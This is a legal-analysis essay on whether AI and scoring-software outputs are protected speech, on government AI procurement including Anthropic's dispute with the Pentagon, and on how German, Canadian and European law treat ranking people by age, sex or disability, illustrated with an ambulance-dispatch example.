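If a vendor establishes that a dispatch score is its own expression, it will find it harder to blame anyone else for the score. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. The federal immunity that protects websites from liability for other people's posts therefore did not cover the recommendations, and a mother whose 10-year-old daughter had died attempting a "blackout challenge" could sue.

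### Whether the outputs are speech

xAI relies heavily on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which also came from Colorado. Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites but not for same-sex couples, and the state's law against discrimination by businesses would have required her to serve them. The Supreme Court ruled for her, 6–3, because the state would have been compelling her to create speech she did not believe in. But Smith and Colorado had agreed beforehand that her websites would be expressive and that she would write and design each one herself. xAI would have to prove what Smith's opponents conceded. Grok's users also ask for most of what it writes, which makes it less clear whose message it is.

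*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first case in which a court directly considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

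xAI's better argument rests on its users' right to receive speech, because that right does not depend on finding a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The ruling protected the American readers, even though the foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. A skeptic could distinguish chatbot output from those pamphlets, which had authors who meant something by them. Still, it would be strange if a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor merely because no person wrote the sentences. Courts will probably protect conversations with chatbots in some way, whatever they decide about who is speaking.

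### Whether a score is speech or conduct

If a court accepts all of that, Colorado could still answer that it was regulating discrimination, which is conduct even when a company does it through words or numbers. The Supreme Court gave the standard illustration in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). A ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that does not make the ban a regulation of speech.

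An older case involved something closer to a ranking system. A Pittsburgh newspaper printed help-wanted advertisements in columns headed "Jobs—Male Interest" and "Jobs—Female Interest", and argued that arranging the page was an editorial decision. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court upheld an order against the practice, 5–4, because the headings helped employers discriminate illegally. If a newspaper's layout can lose free speech protection for that reason, software that sorts résumés for an employer surely can too.

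Scores have some free speech protection. In 1999 the federal appeals court that covers Colorado held that the credit-rating company Moody's (unrelated to *Moody v. NetChoice*) could not be liable for publishing a negative opinion of a school district's bonds. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information, even data about doctors' prescriptions, as speech. But in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Court gave less protection to a false credit report sent privately to five subscribers, because the report concerned no public issue. A hiring score that one employer buys and acts on looks more like the private credit report than the published opinion on bonds.

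If a law targets conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict no more speech than that interest requires. This test is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. xAI says Colorado would have failed either test because the act covered far more than decisions. For example, it says, a judge who asked an AI system to list clerkship applicants' names, schools and grades in a spreadsheet would have brought the system under the act.

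That objection has force for a general-purpose model. Colorado's duty fell on the developer as well as the employer, and a developer that retrains Grok to give fairer hiring advice may also change Grok's answers to questions unrelated to hiring. The objection has much less force for a program that only scores job applicants. A court could sensibly have blocked the act for general-purpose models and upheld it for applicant-scoring programs.

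### Making companies explain themselves

xAI's separate claim against the act's disclosure rules matters more now, because Colorado's replacement law still imposes disclosure duties. The company argues that the First Amendment protects a speaker from having to state facts as well as opinions.

Courts are more tolerant of compelled speech when a business must disclose facts about its own product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. It said a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that required clinics opposed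 to abortion to post notices about free or low-cost abortions elsewhere. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make the social media company X report how it defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

Colorado's first act was closer to the last of these cases. It required xAI to describe how it managed the risk of "algorithmic discrimination", a contested idea that the company would have had to adopt to write the statement. A notice that software influenced a decision, or an explanation of which facts counted against an applicant, is closer to the lawyer's disclosure about court costs. xAI's chance of success against the new law therefore depends on the details of Colorado's final rules.

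### When the government is the customer

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", is meant to shape models' values without regulating them. Its truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Its neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

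The order directed the budget office to give vendors latitude, for instance by letting them disclose a model's system prompt or evaluations, instead of its weights, to comply. Vought's memorandum M-26-04 turned the principles into contract terms. GSA's first draft of its own clause, in March 2026, would also have barred a model from refusing an agency's request because of the developer's policies.

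If Congress imposed the neutrality principle on every chatbot in the country, the law would face much the same objections that xAI raised against Colorado, because the principle names one ideology as its example of dogma. The principle is much easier to defend as a purchasing rule, since a government has to choose what its own tools produce, just as it chooses the textbooks it buys for military academies.

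Four Supreme Court cases mark out how far that freedom goes.

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the most favorable precedent for the government. Federal rules barred family-planning clinics from counseling patients about abortion in projects that used federal money. The Court upheld the rules, 5–4, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. The clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programs that used other money.

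*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) upheld, 8–1, a law that required officials awarding arts grants to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. The Court reasoned that the law only required officials to consider these factors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that using grants to penalize disfavored viewpoints would be a different case. A vendor might cite that warning to challenge an order that names DEI. The government would answer that the grants paid artists to express themselves, whereas it buys software to do its own work.

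Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of what they say on public issues. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer, and the government still wins if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway.

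The last case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), provides the most useful test for AI contracts. Congress funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes. The Court struck down the requirement, 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. The pledge was an unconstitutional condition because a group could not profess one belief within the program and another outside it. Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since the government can always define its program broadly enough to include the condition.

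Under that test, a term about how a model behaves when federal employees use it defines what the government is buying, but a term requiring the vendor's public model to follow the same principles would control the vendor's speech outside that purchase. The final GSA clause mostly avoids this problem because it generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally.

Maintaining two versions of a model costs money, so a vendor may decide to give everyone the version that satisfies the federal government. A court would probably not count that as compulsion, because the vendor remains free to sell a different model to the public. Users might still get the government's choice of values, even though no official imposed it on them.

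The government also has less freedom to dictate a model's values when the model speaks for someone else. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a condition that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws on behalf of poor clients. Those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. A model that drafts an agency's memos speaks for the agency, but a federally funded chatbot that helped people appeal benefit decisions would look more like the lawyers.

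### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits test what happens when a vendor refuses the government's terms and explains why. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

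When the department demanded terms allowing all lawful uses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and offered to help the department move to another vendor. At the same time, he argued for limits on military AI in an essay and an interview with the *New York Times*. On February 26, 2026, he said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the terms.

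The penalties came the next day, with posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling".

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim. She applied the retaliation test, which requires a plaintiff to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then avoid liability only by proving that it would have done the same thing without that motive.

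The government argued that the case involved a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin answered that negotiations can raise matters of great public importance, and that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on government use of advanced AI. The government also argued that it would have seen the same security risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin found otherwise, since officials had worked under the same restrictions for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in an internal memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

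The government's one argument about the model itself, as Lawfare reported it, was that undisclosed guardrails, built in to carry out the company's private moral views, could endanger soldiers and civilians. Lin noted that the department tested each model before using it. She also noted that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, which the government had by then stopped disputing.

She declined to apply the more lenient balancing test from *Umbehr*, because barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. She added that the government would lose under that test too. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not give a yes or no answer.

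Lin did not decide Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. Her ruling protects what the company said about its limits, but it does not establish that the limits, or the training that makes Claude observe them, are speech. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal because both sides asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

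### The opposite result in Washington

The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under that law. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed to hear the case quickly and ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

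Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech. But he found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and in his view it requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, the department could not remove the risk by keeping an old version.

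Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought it covered subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat.

The two courts reviewed overlapping but different actions. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both full of hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems. The 2013 case on AIDS funding may help explain the results, although Lin's ruling rested on retaliation. Keeping Claude out of military systems concerns what the department buys, while forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic reaches far beyond those purchases. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued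 to the D.C. Circuit that even the narrower exclusion was an unconstitutional condition.

But the courts also disagreed about motive, which matters for any company that puts its values into its products. On Katsas's reasoning, the government may not punish a company for arguing that AI should have limits, but may exclude it for insisting on them. That is sensible if the government only buys from another company instead, but harder to accept if it also officially finds that the excluded company endangers national security, which can scare off other customers. Lin recorded that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts after the announcements.

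On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

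### Speech in the dispatch example

A vendor required to program the life-years formula would probably lose a claim that the state is forcing it to express a view about whose life matters more. The state is regulating where ambulances go, and the software uses the scores to carry that out. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but that government may regulate what the code does under a more lenient test. That case concerned a program for unlocking DVDs, and the reasoning fits a dispatch program even better. A dispatcher also wouldn't take the score for the vendor's opinion, since the statute prescribes it. In *FAIR*, the Court rejected law schools' claim that hosting military recruiters made them endorse the military's policies, partly because students could tell hosting from endorsement.

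The vendor would have a stronger case if the state went beyond the ranking. Each of these additions would raise a real speech question:

| What the state adds | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The screen must show that age affected the score | Probably lawful, because it states a fact about the product |
| The vendor must tell families that younger people deserve priority | Probably unlawful, because it is the state's opinion |
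| The vendor may not show dispatchers how a survival-only rule would rank the callers | Hard to defend, because it suppresses accurate information |
| Every chatbot sold in the state must favor younger people whenever users ask about rationing | Almost certainly unlawful |

The analysis is much the same if the county replaces the formula with a general-purpose language model. If the county writes "prefer the younger person" into the instructions for its own dispatch system, it is directing its own tool, and the model's maker can still say something else to everyone else. The maker would have a speech claim only if the state ordered it to train that preference into the model it sells to the public.

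A county that buys the software has still more freedom. It can specify the life-years formula in the tender and reject any vendor that prefers survival-only ranking. It could not require the winner to use life-years for hospitals in other states, or to sign a statement that survival-only ranking is wrong, because those terms would control what the vendor does and says outside the contract.

Suppose the vendor's chief doctor then writes a newspaper article calling the formula cruel to old people, and the county cancels the contract a week later. Under *Umbehr*, the vendor could win if the county canceled because of the article. To defend itself, the county would have to show that it would have canceled anyway, for example because the software kept crashing. Its officials' emails from that week would probably decide the case.

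## Ranking people under other countries' constitutions

An American court would probably uphold the age-only rule, because age gets only rational-basis review. A German or Canadian court might well strike it down under its own constitution. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, and German courts take this to mean that the state may not treat anyone as a mere object. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both list age among the traits by which government may not discriminate.

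### Shooting down a hijacked plane

In January 2003, an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank before landing peacefully. Two years later, Germany's parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane as a last resort if someone meant to use it to kill people.

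Six people challenged the act on the ground that they flew often. The German judges let the case proceed, because nobody could reasonably expect the six to wait until they were aboard such a plane. American judges would surely have dismissed it because the harm was too remote, as they did with the suits over New York's COVID-19 drugs.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) invalidated the state's power to shoot down a hijacked plane to save other people. The court held that the passengers and crew cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and that using their deaths as a means of saving others denies them the value that every human being has.

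The government's defenders had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. Suppose a plane carries 100 passengers with ten minutes to live and is heading for a tower with 1,000 people inside. Shooting it down would shorten the passengers' lives by about 17 hours in total and might save 1,000 people, but no German statute could authorize it. The state has a duty to protect the people in the tower, but it may use only constitutional means.

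The judgment has two limits that matter for sending ambulances. First, it allowed, in principle, shooting down a plane with only attackers aboard, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. (The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to use military weapons at home in this way.) Second, it concerned deliberate killing, and a state that sends its only ambulance to a 40-year-old does not kill the 70-year-old who waits.

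### What a self-driving car may count

Germany has since applied these ideas to software. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a panel on self-driving cars, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), proposed 20 rules. Under these rules, cars must put human life ahead of animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, their software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, and it may not "offset" victims against one another.

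The commission did accept that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justified, which seems to conflict with the ban on offsetting. It distinguished this case from the hijacked plane, where the state knows whom it would be killing. When engineers write a car's software, nobody knows who will be in its path. If a rule lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although nobody can tell in advance which few people will react badly.

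It could not agree on what should happen when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought losing as few lives as possible would seem reasonable in that case, but recommended further study.

Part of this became law in 2021, through a clause in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on driverless vehicles. If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. Manufacturers must meet this requirement to get an operating permit, according to a research paper from the Bundestag (2023). So the German government does dictate to private companies a limit on how their systems trade off lives. The clause doesn't address how many people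 are at risk, so it doesn't settle whether a car may swerve toward one person to avoid three.

### Forty million votes

Most people surveyed on this would program the car differently. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put crash scenarios on a website and asked visitors, "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes had failed, and it could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and the others tested preferences about sex, age, fitness, social status, number of people, and humans versus pets. The software also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

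The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so the younger group survived about three times in four. They also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors gave personal details, and among them people leaned the same way on each question whether they were men or women, rich or poor, religious or secular.

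A state that cited such a majority to defend the age-only rule would be relying on weak evidence of what its people want, because visitors chose to take part in the survey. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat it as the final word. The preference for the young was also much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Every death in the survey was certain, so it can't help a legislature decide whether a 70-year-old with twice the gain of a 40-year-old should go first, which is the choice the life-years formula determines.

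Even a perfect poll would not be enough to justify counting age. If a majority's wish were enough, it would also justify letting homeless people die before executives, which the same visitors also preferred. American courts let majorities decide most questions about age because they trust ordinary politics to protect the old. But in Germany, Article 79 of the Basic Law bars even a constitutional amendment that would infringe the principle of human dignity. Polls could still help with choices that the constitution leaves open, such as the question about numbers that the commission did not resolve.

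### German rulings on triage

During the pandemic, Germany had no statute on who should get an intensive care bed if beds ran out. Doctors looked to guidelines from DIVI, the intensive care doctors' association. A group of disabled people complained to the Constitutional Court that parliament had left them unprotected.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) agreed that the German parliament had broken the constitution by failing to pass any protection for disabled people. The Basic Law says that no one may be disadvantaged because of disability. The court held that where lives are at stake and people cannot protect themselves, this clause obliges the state to act against discrimination by others, including private hospitals. American constitutional law has no comparable duty, and the usual question there is whether a legislature may write a ranking rule at all.

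The court let parliament choose what kind of rule to adopt, but it drew a distinction that closely fits the dispatch example. Doctors may rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because that does not judge what a life is worth. Ranking them by long-term survival would regularly push disabled people down the list, because some have shorter life expectancies and doctors wrongly assume that others do. The decision would then be about "maximising human lifespans" instead of whether the patient survives the illness. The judges also worried about DIVI's use of a frailty scale, which could give someone a low rating merely because they need help with daily tasks.

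In December 2022 Germany's parliament added section 5c to the infection protection statute. It allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and it expressly ruled out age, disability and remaining life expectancy. If it had covered ambulances, it would have made every version of the dispatch law illegal except the survival-only rule.

The section lasted less than three years. Doctors complained that it interfered with their professional judgment, and in a decision published on November 4, 2025 the court declared it void for violating occupational freedom, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025). The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that such interference can be lawful in principle, but that the federal parliament had no power to enact these rules.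 Federal lawmakers may legislate to combat infectious diseases, and the court did not think that dividing up scarce beds does that, so its reason had little to do with triage ethics.

Germany's federal and state disability commissioners stressed in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court had not considered the substance, and they called on the 16 states to agree on uniform rules. The new decision does not retract what the court said about life expectancy in 2021, so a state that allowed doctors to rank patients by life expectancy would invite another complaint.

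### Lists that include age

Section 15 of Canada's Charter guarantees equality without discrimination based on race, national or ethnic origin, color, religion, sex, age, or mental or physical disability, so age and race fall under the same clause. A person challenging a law must show that it treats them differently because of a listed or similar trait, and that the difference reinforces or worsens a disadvantage. The government must then justify the discrimination under section 1 by proving that the law has a pressing aim, that it serves that aim while limiting the right as little as reasonably possible, and that its benefits outweigh its harm.

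Courts can still uphold age rules despite the list. Canada paid a lump-sum death benefit to the surviving spouses of federal employees, and cut it by 10% for each year the employee had lived past 65, so the widow of someone who died at 70 got half. In *Withler v. Canada* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the reduction. It looked at the benefits as a package, and found that older widows usually had a survivor's pension and needed the lump sum less.

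Canadian law also makes unequal effects easier to challenge, because claimants don't have to prove intent. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled for three policewomen who had shared jobs while raising children and could not buy back full pension credit for that time. The pension rules did not mention sex, but nearly everyone who shared a job was a woman. A Black caller challenging the learned dispatch model could rely on *Fraser*.

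The caller would still need good evidence, as Jeffrey Ewert found. Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tests that Canada's prison service used to estimate psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had worked mostly with non-Indigenous people, and nobody had established that the tests were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, because the service had known of the concern for years and had done too little to check. But the Court rejected his equality claim under the Charter, because he had not proved that the tests overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

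In the European Union, a written ban on sex discrimination changed the price of insurance. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging men and women different amounts, but it let governments make an exemption, with no end date, where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats sued.

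In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from December 21, 2012. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had argued that sex only stands in for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that nobody would accept insurance priced by race. The court reasoned more narrowly that an exemption that could last forever contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment and was incompatible with the Charter's articles on sex equality. The result resembles *Norris*, the American pension case, but applies to every insurer in the EU, not just to employers. A rule that ranked people for ambulances using sex-based mortality tables would look very weak by comparison, since the state would be using much the same tables to decide something more important than a premium.

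Insurers may still price by age. The Charter lists age beside sex, but EU legislation has never banned age-based insurance prices.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Germany, the United Kingdom and most other European countries, does not list age as a banned ground of discrimination, but the European Court of Human Rights reads its ban on discrimination by "other status" to include age. Portugal's highest administrative court had cut the damages of a woman whom a botched operation had left in pain and unable to have normal sexual relations, partly because she was already 50 and had two children. In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), the European court ruled for her, 5–2, because the Portuguese judges had relied on a stereotype about older women. That stereotype concerned the quality of her remaining years, so it is closer to a QALY weight than to the age-only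 rule.

### European rulings on public scoring systems

Europeans have also sued over government software that scores people. When they have won, it has mostly been on privacy grounds or because no proper statute authorized the system. Discrimination often made these systems controversial, but it seldom decided the case.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began testing a program in 2018 that predicted a job seeker's chance of finding work. It planned to concentrate training on people with middling prospects and to send those with poor prospects to cheaper support. One published version of the model added up weights for each person and converted the sum into a probability:

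chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

The model started everyone at 0.10 and subtracted 0.14 for being a woman, 0.70 for being 50 or older and 0.15 for having care duties, which it counted only against women. With every other input at its baseline, it gave a man under 30 a 52% chance of work. A woman over 50 who looked after a relative had a total of −0.89, which gave her a 29% chance.

The service told its critics that the model only described how employers behave. That may be true, but the service would have used the description to decide who got help, so a woman could lose a training place because employers had discriminated against women like her. An American court would apply intermediate scrutiny to the model's deduction for sex, and *Craig v. Boren*, the beer case, suggests that an accurate average would not be enough to justify it.

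The Austrian litigation has been about data protection instead. In August 2020 the data protection authority ordered the service to stop using the program from January 2021, because no sufficiently specific law authorized that kind of profiling. A federal administrative court cancelled the order in December 2020. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back to determine how heavily counselors would rely on the score. EU privacy law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law with safeguards permits them, and the EU's Court of Justice had ruled two weeks earlier that a score can itself be such a decision if its recipients rely heavily on it. Neither the authority's order nor the 2023 ruling depended on whether the deductions for sex and age were lawful.

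From 2014, Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computerized interview with 24 scored questions. The data included age, sex and disability, and people in the third profile could get very little help. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the system, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute what personal data job centers collected, instead of leaving this to a minister's regulation. Parliament could have copied the same questions into a statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019.

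The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data such as tax, benefit, housing and debt records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials had used it only in poorer neighborhoods. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The judges treated the risk that it would discriminate against poor people and immigrants as another reason it needed to be transparent. They used the Convention because the Dutch constitution forbids courts to review acts of parliament against the constitution itself.

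Another Dutch case was decided on discrimination, though a regulator brought it. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using applicants' nationality in a program that flagged risky claims for childcare benefits. The authority treated discriminatory processing as a breach of privacy law, so it didn't need to rely on the constitution either.

The British case came closest to a ruling on bias. South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by in Cardiff and compared them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a resident whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, sued. In *R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the law gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, which violated Bridges's right to private life. It also held that the police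 had breached their duty under the Equality Act to consider how their policies affect different groups, because they had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons.

Bridges did not have to show that the software was biased. The duty required the police to find out whether it was, and the court said they could not delegate this. The duty gives officials a reason to test, whereas American equal protection law can reward a county for not testing its model. A county in England that bought the learned dispatch model without an audit would be open to legal challenge even before anyone had measured a gap.

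### The age-only rule in Germany, Canada and the EU

A German state that adopted the age-only rule would have some respectable arguments for it. Unlike the Aviation Security Act, the rule would not authorize anyone to kill. The Basic Law's list of protected traits includes sex, race and disability but not age. The rule also avoids the specific problem the court identified in 2021. Suppose two 40-year-old callers each have a gain of 0.20, but one has a disability that will probably limit her to 20 more years of life. The learned model might score her 4.0 and the other caller 8.2. The age-only rule would score both 8.2 because they are the same age.

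The state could even borrow the ethics commission's argument about risk and say that, before anyone knows who will call, a rule that saves the most years is in everybody's interest, much like compulsory vaccination. That argument works only if the rule reduces everyone's risk equally, but the age-only rule raises the risk for people who are already old.

The other arguments against the rule are stronger. Under the 2006 judgment, life has the same protection however long it will last, but the age-only rule gives a 70-year-old's survival about 40% of the weight of a 40-year-old's. The 2021 order approved ranking by the chance of surviving the emergency because that avoids comparing the worth of lives. Even the commission's tentative view that as few lives as possible should be lost among people already in danger favors the survival-only rule.

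German judges also examine age limits more closely than American judges do. On September 23, 2025, the same day as its triage decision, the Constitutional Court held that a retirement age of 70 for lawyers who also work as notaries violated occupational freedom, according to the notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Missouri was allowed to retire its judges at the same age. The German court accepted that the limit was meant to make room for younger lawyers, but many places had too few applicants for it to do much good. The court would expect a stronger justification for a rule about ambulances than for one about notaries, so it would probably strike down the age-only rule, although it has never decided whether ranking callers by age violates dignity.

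In Canada, the caller could easily show that the rule treats her differently because of her age, a trait listed in the Charter. The state would answer, citing *Withler*, that older callers have already had more years of life. But the widows in that case who got half the death benefit usually had a pension to live on, while a caller who doesn't get an ambulance has nothing to fall back on. If the court found discrimination, the state would have to prove that a milder rule would not achieve its goal. That might be hard, because the state could rank callers by how much they would gain and use age only to separate those whose gains are nearly equal. This would save fewer years of life than the full formula but would burden older callers far less.

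EU law might not apply to the dispatch rule. The Charter binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law, and each country organizes its own health services. But the EU's AI Act classifies software that sets priorities for ambulances as high-risk and regulates how developers build and test it. A caller could argue that a government using such software is implementing EU law, so the Charter's ban on age discrimination applies. That argument is untested, and a government could reply that the AI Act regulates the quality of the software but not the order in which callers get ambulances.

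A Canadian province that lost in court could still keep the age-only rule in force by using section 33 of the Charter, which lets a legislature declare that a statute will operate despite the equality guarantee. Each declaration lasts up to five years and can be renewed. An ordinary majority could pass one, but it would have to say openly that it was overriding older people's rights.
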